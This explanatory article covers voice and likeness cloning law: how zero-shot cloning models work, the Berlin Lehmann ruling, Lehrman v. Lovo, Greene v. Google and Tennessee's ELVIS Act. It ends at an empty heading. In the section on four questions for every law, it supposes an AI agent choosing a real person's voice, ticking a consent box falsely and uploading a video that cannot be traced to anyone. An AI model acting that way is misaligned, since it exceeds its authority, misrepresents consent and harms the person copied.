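# Voice and likeness cloning laws and whether they can be enforced against AI systems

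## What voice and likeness laws protect and whom they can hold liable

Voice and likeness laws give people some control over copies of how they sound and look. The older laws developed in response to advertisers who hired a soundalike or printed a celebrity's photograph without permission. Since 2024, legislatures in several countries have been rewriting these laws to address AI. A voice clone is computer-made speech or singing that sounds like a particular real person. The broader term "digital replica" means a realistic computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, in a recording, image or video they did not perform or appear in.

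German audiences know the actor Manfred Lehmann as the dubbed voice of Bruce Willis. In September 2023 his lawyer wrote to a YouTuber who had posted two videos mocking the government of the day, each of which ended by promoting the YouTuber's online shop. The narrator sounded like Lehmann, but Lehmann had not recorded the narration. The YouTuber said that AI software had suggested the voice, that it sounded heroic, and that paying for it brought the right to use it. On 20 August 2025 a Berlin regional court, LG Berlin II (2025), ordered the YouTuber to pay Lehmann €4,000, its estimate of what a licence would have cost, and €1,155.80 for his lawyer's letters. The published judgment omits the names, but a post on an intellectual property blog, The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025), identifies Lehmann. He sued only the YouTuber, not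 the company behind the software.

### How voice cloning works

A cloning tool is a text-to-speech model with one extra input, a recording of the voice to copy. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes one such model, from the French company Mistral. A program called a codec cuts the recording into 80-millisecond slices and turns each slice into 37 whole numbers. One number mostly represents what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 represent how it sounds. Three seconds of speech, the shortest sample the model supports, becomes about 1,400 numbers.

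The model then receives those numbers, followed by the text the user wants to hear. It predicts the spoken content of one slice after another, much as a chatbot continues a sentence, until it produces a marker that ends the audio. For each slice, a smaller network takes eight steps to refine random noise into the 36 numbers for the sound. Finally, the codec runs in reverse to turn the numbers into a waveform.

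A model can clone a person's voice without being retrained on that person, which engineers call zero-shot cloning. During training, the model learned how a short sample of a voice relates to further speech, and it can apply that to a new voice. This matters for the law because a developer can release a cloning model without having chosen, or even heard of, the people its users will copy.

*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, also reports voice cloning from three seconds of audio, using a family of models trained on more than five million hours of speech. The quickest version produces its first sound in 97 milliseconds, fast enough for a live phone call. Mistral and Alibaba both released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, outside the developer's control. Mistral's licence prohibits commercial use and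 Alibaba's allows it, though licence terms are unlikely to deter fraudsters.

Commercial services require slightly more audio and charge very little. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* sets a minimum of ten seconds and recommends one to two minutes. In November 2026 ElevenLabs charged $1 for the first month of its cheapest plan with cloning and $6 a month after that. Voice cloning is also spreading to video. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) added one small component and some further training to a model that generates video with sound, and the resulting model matched voices more closely than five specialised speech tools.

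Listeners usually mistake a voice clone for the person it copies. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs' tool and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged them to be the same person in 83% of pairs. For two different real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They identified the clones 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that clones can sound as real as recordings, although they had first removed breaths and background noise from both. Both studies used tools older than the 2026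 models described above.

### The chain of people

Like Lehmann's case, most disputes about cloning involve several people and companies besides the person copied. The developer builds the AI model or tool. The deployer puts the system to use, for example by running it as a service for customers. The user gives the instruction that produces the clone. The platform, which was YouTube in Lehmann's case, carries what users post.

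One party can have more than one of these roles. ElevenLabs builds models and runs them for subscribers, so it is a developer and a deployer. Someone who downloads Qwen3-TTS to a laptop is a deployer and a user, and Alibaba, which developed the model, may never learn what they did with it. This affects what evidence is available. ElevenLabs states that it can trace all audio from its models to the user responsible, but for a model on a private laptop, there may be no such record outside the laptop.

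A cloning service may know who its customers are but nothing about the people they copy. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment published by the American consumer group Consumer Reports in March 2025, found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that ElevenLabs was one of the four, and that its users only had to tick a box declaring that they had the legal right to clone the voice. The other two companies, Descript and Resemble AI, had made unauthorised cloning harder. A ticked box may help a company blame the user afterwards, but it does not show whether the person copied agreed.

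Some cases of voice cloning involve no platform. Arshad describes a phone call that Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, received in May 2026. A man claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologising. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time. Arshad attributes the voice to AI cloning, and police were still investigating in October. A takedown procedure would not have helped Del Mastro, because a phone call leaves nothing online to remove.

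### Property, dignity and copyright

In the United States, the main tool is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, image or voice. Much like property, it can be licensed and, in many states, inherited. Many other legal systems instead have a personality right, which protects a person's dignity and identity as well as their commercial value. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of the Berlin case, *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator (Regional Court Berlin II)*, German courts treat the "right to the own voice" as part of a general right of personality that the constitution guarantees.

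Whether a country has a property-style right or a dignity right matters most to people who are not famous. A property-style right suits Lehmann because his voice has a market price. It fits Del Mastro's daughter badly because nobody was buying or selling her voice and the caller was not advertising anything. Her complaint, if she has one apart from the fraud on her mother, is that a stranger used her identity to terrify her family, which is closer to what a dignity right covers.

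Courts mix the two ideas. LG Berlin II set the award by market rates, relying on a 1999 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that personality rights also protect financial interests. It also treated the infringement as serious because viewers might think Lehmann endorsed the YouTuber's politics and the shop's "woke zero" T-shirts. The method of copying made no difference. Citing a 1989 Hamburg decision about an impressionist who imitated a dead comedian, the judges asked whether a significant part of the audience would take the voice for Lehmann's. Comments under the videos that mentioned him by name helped show that they would. The satire defence failed because the jokes were about the government. The YouTuber used Lehmann's voice to attract clicks and could still mock ministers without it. This is a first-instance judgment, so other German courts may weigh the competing interests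 differently.

Copyright does not protect a voice or a face as such. It protects original works, which in European law means works that reflect the "author's own intellectual creation", and people do not author their own voice or face. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, Karttunen's briefing for the European Parliament, points out that even the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer and not to the person in it. In American law, the owner of a sound recording can object when someone copies the recorded sounds, but not when someone makes a new recording that imitates them, which is what a cloning tool normally produces. The use of clips as input to the tool may give rise to a separate copyright claim, but the right to bring it will often belong to a studio or a record label.

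### Liability, knowledge and removal

Lehmann's case was civil, which means the person copied sues. That person can win money or an order to stop, but has to identify the defendant and pay a lawyer in the meantime. In Lehmann's case, nearly two years passed between the first letter and the judgment. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the police can obtain phone and bank records that a private person would have to ask a court for. But the standard of proof is higher, and the prosecution usually has to show that the defendant meant to do wrong.

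Claimants in civil cases often struggle to prove how much money they lost. Lehmann could do so because a witness who had arranged work for him for years testified that he was the most-booked advertising voice in Germany, and that fees for adverts with pictures started at around €1,800. Most people have no such witness. Statutory damages avoid this problem because the statute sets a sum or a range, and the claimant need not prove any loss. US copyright law, for instance, normally allows $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed.

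Laws also differ in what the defendant must have known, and the Berlin judgment applied two standards. The €4,000 was a claim for unjust enrichment, so the YouTuber had to pay for using something of value that belonged to Lehmann, regardless of what the YouTuber believed about the voice. The lawyer's costs depended on fault, and the court found it enough that the YouTuber "could have recognized" the infringement. Other laws require actual knowledge, meaning awareness of the specific fact that makes an act unlawful rather than a general suspicion. Developers seldom have this knowledge. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another recent cloning model, states in its ethics section that the model "may enable impersonation" and voice synthesis without consent. That shows awareness of a risk, which falls well short of knowing that a particular user is copying a particular person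 without consent.

A complaint can give a platform the knowledge it was missing. Under notice and takedown, a platform must remove material after receiving a valid complaint about it. The usual incentive is a safe harbour, which protects a service from liability as long as it meets stated conditions such as prompt removal. Karttunen notes that in the European Union, a notice must give a precise and sufficiently substantiated explanation of why the material is illegal, which is difficult for a layperson when the right comes from case law rather than statute. Removal also doesn't stop the uploader from posting the clip again elsewhere.

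Section 230, a US federal law, also shields online platforms from most liability for content that someone else supplied. It has an exception for intellectual property law, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers a state right of publicity.

### Four questions for every law

A voice or likeness law can be strict on paper and still fail the person copied at any of four points:

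1. Which act does the law forbid? It may be making the clone, publishing it, using it to sell something, or supplying the tool.
2. Who can be the defendant?
3. What must the defendant have known?
4. How can the person copied, or the police, find the defendant?

All four questions were easy to answer in the Berlin case. The forbidden act was using the voice commercially without consent, the defendant was whoever ran the channel, and the licence fee did not depend on what the defendant knew. The YouTuber was also easy to reach, because they ran a shop and answered a lawyer's letter. In the Martinez case, the first three questions are almost as easy, but the caller is hard to find. A fake kidnapping for ransom is a crime with or without AI, and the caller plainly knew it was fake.

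AI agents complicate all four. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using outside tools and accounts. The Berlin YouTuber blamed the software for suggesting the voice, but a person had still accepted the suggestion and posted the videos. Suppose instead that someone had only told an agent to promote the shop, and the agent had picked the voice, ticked the consent box and uploaded the video. To enforce a law against publishing a clone, a court would then have to decide who published it, and nobody can sue the agent because it is not a legal person. The user, the deployer and the developer could each blame one of the others, and possibly none of them knew whose voice it was, or that the video had a voice in it. If the agent used an open-weight model and accounts it had opened itself, it might be possible to trace the video only to an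 account with no real person's name on it.

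## Lehrman v. Lovo: older publicity law applied to a voice clone

Like the court in Berlin, American courts already had rulings about human impressionists when AI voice clones arrived. The best known is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency had licensed a song that Bette Midler had made popular, but she declined to sing it for a car advert. The agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to "sound as much as possible like" Midler's record, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). Copyright law did not forbid the imitation, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let Midler sue under California's common law, which judges develop case by case. It reasoned that a voice is "more personal than any work of authorship".

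The ruling covered only professional singers with distinctive and widely known voices, and only when a seller deliberately imitated the voice to sell a product. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same court applied the ruling to a radio advert for Doritos in which a performer imitated Tom Waits's gravelly singing, and it upheld a jury's award to Waits. Neither case would have helped an unknown person, or a famous person whose voice happened to resemble the one in an advert.

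California also has a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, which protects people whether or not they are famous. It applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell them, without consent. Claimants can recover the greater of their actual loss or $750, plus the defendant's profits from the use. But in *Midler* the Ninth Circuit took "voice" in this statute to mean the claimant's actual voice, which is why Midler had to rely on the common law. A clone is hard to classify under that reading because the person never spoke the words, but a computer worked out the sound from recordings of their actual voice.

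New York has no common-law claim like Midler's. Instead, section 50 of its Civil Rights Law forbids the use "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" of a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" without that person's written consent. Section 51 lets the person sue. Under *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), the ruling in Lehrman's case, the claimant must show that the defendant used their voice in New York for advertising or trade without written consent. The claimant does not have to prove fame or a knowing use, although a jury can add punitive damages if the use was knowing. Legislators did not write these provisions with AI in mind, unlike Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the state laws that followed it.

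### Two jobs on Fiverr

In May 2024, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sued Lovo, which sold subscriptions to a text-to-speech tool called Genny. On 10 July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimants' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the account in Oetken's opinion is the actors' version of events.

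In October 2019, a user called "tomlsg" asked Sage on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, to record what he described as test scripts for radio adverts. Sage asked how he would use the recordings, and he replied that they would stay inside the company and "will not require rights of any sort". She asked specifically about broadcasting and got the same answer. She delivered the recordings for $400. The actors allege that tomlsg was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders.

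Lehrman was even more careful. In May 2020, "User25199087" offered him work for "research purposes", which the user said were internal and academic. Lehrman asked the user to guarantee that the scripts would not be used for any other project and to confirm that nobody would rearrange them. He received both assurances in writing and was paid $1,200. Lovo's lawyers later identified the user as a Lovo employee.

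In July 2023, the two actors heard an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* whose AI narrator sounded like Lehrman. MIT, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. On Lovo's website, the actors found Lehrman's voice on sale as "Kyle Snow", apparently the software's default voice, and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played part of Sage's original recording next to its clone of her voice in a pitch to investors, then posted the presentation on YouTube.

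The actors' lawyer wrote to Lovo that August. Lovo replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, that its use was "fully permissioned", that sales were "negligible", and that it had removed the voices anyway. The actors say the voices stayed available.

### Which claims survived

The contract claim was the most straightforward. New York law requires a signed written record of an agreement that the parties cannot complete within a year, and Lovo argued that the Fiverr messages did not qualify because they did not name everyone involved. Oetken disagreed because any symbol, including a username, can serve as a signature if the sender means to be bound. This claim depended on Lehrman and Sage having asked the right questions before recording, and most people whose voices are cloned never deal with the cloner.

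The trademark claims failed. The actors relied on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which lets people sue over false suggestions that they are associated with a product. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark and that its owner need not be a celebrity. But a trademark identifies where a product comes from, whereas clients hire Lehrman and Sage for the sound itself. He compared an earlier case in which Babe Ruth's daughters sued over a baseball calendar and lost because the photographs of Ruth were part of the calendar's contents and did not indicate who had made it.

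He also worried that Lehrman could sue a new actor who happened to sound like him, because the Lanham Act does not require knowledge or intent. This is a reasonable objection to stretching trademark law, but it has less force against section 50, because the new actor would be using their own voice, while Lovo allegedly used Lehrman's.

In a separate Lanham Act claim, the plaintiffs alleged that Lovo's promise to give subscribers "full commercial rights" in what they generated was false advertising. Oetken held that the Act's false advertising provision covers misdescriptions of a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin," and that a false statement about licensing is not one, even if Lovo had no such rights to give.

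Sage could sue for copyright infringement over the clip in the investor presentation, because Lovo had reproduced her actual recording and had not bought Fiverr's more expensive package for promotional use. Neither actor had a copyright claim over the clones' output, because copyright in a recording does not cover imitations, and Oetken saw no reason to treat software differently from a tribute singer. The claim that Lovo had helped its subscribers infringe copyright also failed, because the subscribers had not infringed any.

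The actors also argued that Lovo had infringed their copyright by training Genny on the recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim because the complaint did not explain what training is, so he could not tell which of a copyright owner's exclusive rights Lovo had allegedly infringed, or how. He allowed the actors to amend the complaint and suggested that the problem might be easy to fix.

That left New York's publicity law. Lovo's main argument was that the state had added a section in 2021 to cover digital replicas of dead people, so the older law could not already cover replicas of the living. But New York's highest court had ruled in 2018, in the actress Lindsay Lohan's case over a video game, that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under section 50. Oetken concluded that the legislature had seen no need to add replicas of living people because the law already covered them. He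 thought "voice" was, if anything, a broader word than "picture", since it does not suggest any particular medium.

Lovo's use of invented names did not help it either. New York courts often reject claims from people who recognise some of their own traits in a fictional character, but Lovo had allegedly taken the whole voice. Oetken wrote that a rule letting companies escape liability by renaming a voice would open a "massive, judicially created loophole".

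The time limit was a more serious obstacle. A claim under section 51 expires one year after first publication, and Lovo had been publicising the clones for longer than that. But a new publication restarts the one-year period. Oetken reasoned that Genny, unlike an old photograph on a website, kept producing new speech in the actors' voices, so some of their claims were plausibly in time. If other courts agree, a developer that keeps a clone on sale could remain open to claims for as long as customers use it.

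The state consumer protection claims survived because of Lovo's promise of commercial rights, which had not been enough under federal law. New York bans materially misleading conduct towards consumers and does not limit the ban to a list of product qualities, as federal law does. Lovo's customers had paid for voices they were told they could use freely, but using them exposed the customers to lawsuits under sections 50 and 51. Lehrman and Sage had not bought anything from Lovo, but they could sue as competitors who had lost work to it. Oetken dismissed the remaining claims, including fraud and unjust enrichment. New York limits fraud damages to what the victim actually lost, and the Civil Rights Law displaces the unjust enrichment claim, which was the basis on which the Berlin court had awarded Manfred Lehmann his licence fee.

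### Lovo's bankruptcy

The actors rewrote their training claim, and Lovo moved to dismiss it again. Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) called the new version "conclusory" and "speculative". Oetken was due to hear the motion on 16 June 2026.

He never did. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the company filed under Chapter 7 on 27 May. In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a trustee sells the company's assets to pay its creditors, and lawsuits against the company stop automatically. Oetken stayed the case the next day. According to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026), Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure can hardly include much for a lawsuit on behalf of a class of voice actors. The Miami Herald reports that, despite the estimated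 assets, the bankruptcy is listed as a "no-asset" case, which means creditors should expect little or nothing.

The 2025 ruling is therefore useful to other claimants but may be worth very little to Lehrman and Sage. It is only one trial judge's view of what the law would allow if the allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow it. The surviving claims have not gone to trial.

### David Greene and the NotebookLM voice

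Google faces a similar claim over NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into a podcast with a male and a female AI host. David Greene, who presented *Morning Edition* on National Public Radio (NPR) for nearly a decade, says that the male host has his voice. Greene's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a California state court on 23 January, accuses Google of unfair competition, unjust enrichment, and violating section 3344 and the common-law right of publicity. Lovo admitted where its voices came from, but Google denies copying anyone. According to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, a Google spokesperson said that the voice is based on a paid professional actor.

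Greene wants money, but he also has a complaint that fits a dignity right better than a property right. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had read about people using the tool to spread conspiracy theories, and that it was "really troubling" for something that sounded like him to be used that way.

In March, Google (2026) moved the case to federal court. It argued that Greene was complaining about copies of his broadcasts, and that federal copyright law overrides state claims of that kind. If the court had agreed, Greene could have lost his publicity claims altogether, and any copyright in NPR's programmes may well belong to someone else. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case back to state court on 23 July. He held that Greene's claims concerned how NotebookLM's output sounds, regardless of what Google had put into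 it. Google had tried to distinguish *Midler* on the ground that a human did the imitating there, but the court found Greene's claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

Google then filed a demurrer, an objection that a complaint states no valid claim even if everything in it is true. A California judge overruled it, Coats reported on 29 October in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026). Google must now answer the claims, and Greene still has to prove them. Book narrators and others have also sued over training. In August, MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss those claims.

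### Proving that a voice is someone's

Lehrman and Sage had an unusually easy time proving resemblance. Fellow professionals signed statements that they recognised the clones, and Lovo's own publicity had described its clones as "practically indistinguishable" from real voices. Lovo also confirmed in its letter which recordings it had used. Greene has no such letter, so he has to build his case from evidence available outside the company.

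Greene first cites listeners. He says that journalists and users told him about the voice, and he quotes a reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who wrote in October 2024 that it "sounded eerily like" him. The reviewer named Greene more than a year before he sued, which makes this better evidence than the opinion of a witness hired for the case. Still, millions of people have used NotebookLM, and the voice might have reminded them of many different broadcasters. Some listeners would probably have matched it to somebody well known even if Google had never heard of that person. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study also sometimes mistook two real people with similar voices for one person.

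Greene also hired an unnamed forensic company, which gave the match between his voice and the AI host's a "confidence rating" of 53–60% on a scale from −100% to 100%. The company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It found little or no similarity between the AI host and other NPR presenters.

The complaint mentions cosine similarity, a standard measure in speaker recognition. Software converts each recording into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. For two lists *a* and *b*, cosine similarity is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the company's percentages are these values multiplied by 100, as the scale suggests, a score of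 53% does not mean a 53% chance that Google copied Greene. Its significance depends on how often recordings of two different people score that high, and the complaint's description of the test does not give that error rate. A handful of NPR colleagues is a small comparison group, and a large sample of American men with similar accents and broadcasting styles would be far more informative.

Even an excellent match would not show how Google made the voice. The forensic company's chief executive concluded that the model "was trained on" Greene's voice, but an actor who naturally sounds like Greene could produce the same score, as could a model that cloned Greene from a short clip without training on him. The most useful comparison would be with the actor's ordinary speech. If the AI host sounds more like the actor than like Greene, Google has a good answer to the charge of copying.

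However, paying an actor is not a complete defence. Ford's agency paid a singer, but Midler still won because the agency had told that singer to imitate her. Greene needs evidence of intent, such as a casting brief that mentions him, instructions from the recording sessions, or a list of training data that includes his programmes. He can't get this evidence by listening to the product. Surviving the demurrer matters because it lets him ask the court to order Google to hand it over.

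Greene has to base his claims on the sound of the output, "regardless of the precise technical means used", to keep them clear of copyright law, but he will probably need evidence about those means to show that Google acted deliberately. Breyer's order leaves room for such evidence, because it treats any copying of recordings as a way Google might have carried out the misappropriation. At present, the complaint's main argument for intent, that the likeness "cannot be coincidental" given Greene's distinguished career, is weak on its own.

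### What Lovo had to know

Lovo was easy to identify as the defendant because the same company commissioned the recordings, built the model, and sold and advertised the clones. The Fiverr usernames hid its involvement at first, but the podcast's makers could say which tool they had used, and Lovo's reply to a lawyer's letter provided the remaining information.

Lovo's knowledge was hardly in doubt either. Section 51 did not require the actors to prove knowledge, and under California's statute, which does, they could have pointed to Lovo's own account of where the voices came from. Google's denial makes that requirement central to Greene's case. If Google did hire an actor and nobody involved was thinking of Greene, it is hard to see how Google "knowingly" used his voice, however many listeners recognise him.

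The two states may also treat Lovo's customers differently. A small business that chose "Kyle Snow" for an advert would have had no reason to think the voice was Paul Lehrman's, and had Lovo's assurance that it could use the voice commercially. In California, it could argue that it did not knowingly use anyone's voice, at least until Lehrman contacted it. Oetken wrote that in New York, Lovo's customers could be liable just as Lovo could. They had used a living person's voice for trade without his written consent, and liability under the statute does not depend on whether they knew he existed.

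## Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the state laws that followed

The New York and California laws in the Lovo and Google cases mostly concern people who use a voice to sell something. In April 2023, an anonymous producer posted "Heart on My Sleeve", a song whose AI-generated vocals sounded like Drake and The Weeknd. It spread widely before streaming services removed it, and it didn't advertise anything. A free song was much harder to challenge than an advert. Fowler and Fowler (2025) go too far, though, in writing that existing law let anyone release a new work in a famous singer's voice "without any legal repercussions", since Bette Midler won her case in 1988.

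Tennessee had particular reason to act. Its music industry supports more than 61,000 jobs, according to the law firm Benesch, and its 1984 publicity statute did not cover voices. Legislators had passed that statute mainly to ensure that Elvis Presley's rights survived him. In March 2024, the state replaced it with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July that year.

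### What the Act forbids

The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The definition therefore covers imitations, unlike California's statute as the Ninth Circuit interpreted it in *Midler*. The person copied does not have to be famous or alive.

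The Act then creates three kinds of civil liability. The first is largely the 1984 rule with voices added. It applies to anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness for advertising or fundraising without consent.

The publication clause is new and applies to anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it. The clause does not mention AI or require profit, deception or harm. Because "voice" includes a person's actual voice, the clause would literally cover someone who posts a genuine recording of a neighbour after the neighbour has said no.

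The publication clause may protect faces less fully than voices. *Tennessee*, a guide to the state's law on the legal reference site Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, reads the clause as applying regardless of commercial context, which is plainly right for voices. But the Act kept the 1984 definition of "likeness" as the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes", so a defendant who posted a silent deepfake for fun could argue that it was not a "likeness".

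Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, called the statute "dramatically overbroad" in *Will Tennessee's New AI Voice Law Have Unintended Consequences* (2024), and said that new laws should target specific harms. The exemptions do little to address this concern. They cover news, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting uses, among others, but only "to the extent" that the First Amendment already protects them. A marked-up copy of the statute on Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), shows that the old news exemption had no such condition. A satirist who receives a threatening letter therefore can't rely on the satire exemption alone, and may have to argue constitutional law. Violations are also Class A misdemeanours, which can carry almost a year in jail.

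In other respects the Act is narrow. Making a clone and keeping it private does not violate it. Playing a clone to one person over the phone, as in the fake kidnapping call to Deborah Del Mastro, probably doesn't either, because the caller did not make the voice available "to the public".

The ELVIS Act's remedies suit singers best. A court can order the defendant to stop and have infringing copies destroyed. But the Act sets no minimum award, so a claimant who wants money must prove actual losses or the defendant's profits. Only members of the armed forces can recover triple damages and lawyers' fees. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists signed exclusively to them. This may be the most important part of the Act in practice, since labels have lawyers and a reason to look for copies.

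The Act also made it easier to sue newspapers, broadcasters and other media that carry someone else's advert. They were previously liable only if they knew that the advert used a person's identity without permission, but they can now be liable if they reasonably should have known. The law firm Phelps Dunbar warned broadcasters in *The ELVIS Act Protects Artists' Voices but Creates Risks for Media Companies* (2024) that they could be liable for material for which only the advertiser would previously have been liable.

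### Which tools have copying as their "primary purpose"

The third kind of liability applies to anyone who makes available an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The supplier must also know that the person did not authorise making that photograph, voice or likeness available.

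No court has interpreted this test. *The King Is Back in the Digital Era*, by the law firm Proskauer, sets out two possible readings of "primary purpose". It could mean whatever purpose the developer advertises, or it could cover only technology that exclusively and intentionally helps people break the law. Under the second reading, the clause would cover almost nothing, since a developer could escape liability by adding one lawful feature. The first reading gives too much weight to marketing, because the Act also refers to a tool's "function", which a developer can't change by describing the tool differently. A sensible court would probably consider both the advertising and how customers use the product.

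A general speech model should fall outside the clause on either reading. Mistral's Voxtral, for example, can clone voices, but its main function is to read text aloud. The clause also appears to cover tools made to copy someone identifiable in advance, and Mistral does not know whom its users will copy. A claimant might argue that cloning is a function too, and that every clone copies a particular individual. Even if a court accepted that reading of "primary purpose", the knowledge requirement would still be an obstacle.

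A claimant would have a much stronger case against a website that offers a menu of named singers' voices. Its owner could argue that a site with 500 singers does not have the production of any "particular" singer's voice as its primary purpose, but this would perversely make a site safer the more people it copied. The claimant could also reply, based on the statute's wording, that each voice on the menu is itself an algorithm or tool whose only function is to sound like one person. The singer's name on the menu and the absence of a licence would be strong evidence of the owner's knowledge. The same argument could apply to Lovo's "Kyle Snow", despite the invented name, because Lovo knew that the voice came from Paul Lehrman.

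The clearest case for liability is an open-weight model that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, on recordings of one person and then posted online. The file has no use other than imitating that person, and the uploader chose whom to imitate. The uploader would be liable, not the developer of the original model. The site hosting the file also "makes available" the tool, but it may not know that the person objects until it receives a complaint.

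People no longer need to fine-tune a model to copy someone. A user can get the same result by giving a general model a few seconds of audio from an interview. The tool clause probably doesn't cover the general model, and the audio is not a tool for producing anything. The clause therefore works best against businesses that sell convenience, such as a menu of ready-made singers, and it will apply to fewer suppliers as general models improve. The person copied can still use the publication clause, but has to find whoever posted the result.

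### The first lawsuits

The Act produced no judicial opinions in its first year, according to *From Graceland to Capitol Hill*. The first major case involved a human impersonator. In August 2025, Coca-Cola began showing an advert during college football games with a song in a voice like Johnny Cash's. The singer was Shawn Barker, a professional Cash tribute performer. Cash's estate sued in Nashville that November. Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) quotes the estate's allegation that an advertising agency hired the singer so that the advert "sounded as close as possible" to Cash.

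The facts closely resemble *Midler*, and the Act's advertising clause would have covered them without the new provisions on publication or tools. Coca-Cola admitted that the voice was not Cash's, which is no defence if a simulation counts as a voice. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*, the company denied infringement and argued, among other things, that the First Amendment barred the claims and that federal law overrode the state claims. A ruling on either argument would have clarified the law for anyone who might sue or be sued over an AI clone.

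In early December 2026, the two sides agreed to dismiss the case permanently, without a ruling, as Callahan (2026) reports in *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit*. They did not disclose whether Coca-Cola had paid anything.

A case filed a month earlier does concern AI. On 6 November, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno, whose software generates songs from written prompts, in a federal court in California. They allege that Suno trained its models on copyrighted songs and that its users can produce vocals like Presley's. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs submitted almost 50 recordings as examples and want Suno to hand over a full record of its training data. Suno responded that it bars prompts naming specific artists or songs and screens the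 audio and lyrics users upload, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026).

Suno would be hard to sue under the tool clause. People use it to make all kinds of songs, and its filter on artists' names, even if it works badly, suggests that imitating Presley is not its primary purpose. The publication clause may fit better, but the plaintiffs would have to show that Suno itself makes Presley's voice available to the public when it sends a song to one user, and that Suno knew. The recordings could give Suno that knowledge from now on, but they may not prove what it knew before.

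Federal copyright law may also block some claims. Rothman's Roadmap notes that several courts have held that it overrides Tennessee publicity claims based on the use of copyrighted works, and predicts that the argument will matter more now that the state's law is much broader. In David Greene's case against Google, the judge avoided this problem by treating the claims as about how the output sounds. The Presley plaintiffs have combined their voice claims with claims about copying songs in one lawsuit, so Suno will have an obvious reason to argue that both are really the same complaint.

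The potential damages in the case probably come mainly from copyright too. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the ELVIS Act offers nothing comparable. The plaintiffs say that Suno infringed 859 works, which would come to about $129 million at that maximum. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the owners of Presley's and Eminem's music are demanding hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages in their separate suits.

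Callahan also presents a $41 million suit that Presley rights holders filed against Anthropic in October as a test of the Act. But according to So, the suit is about the use of 274 songs to train models. The maximum statutory damages for willful copyright infringement are $150,000 per work, which comes to $41.1 million for 274 songs, so this looks like an ordinary copyright claim. No one appears to have been prosecuted under the Act.

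### California, Illinois and New York

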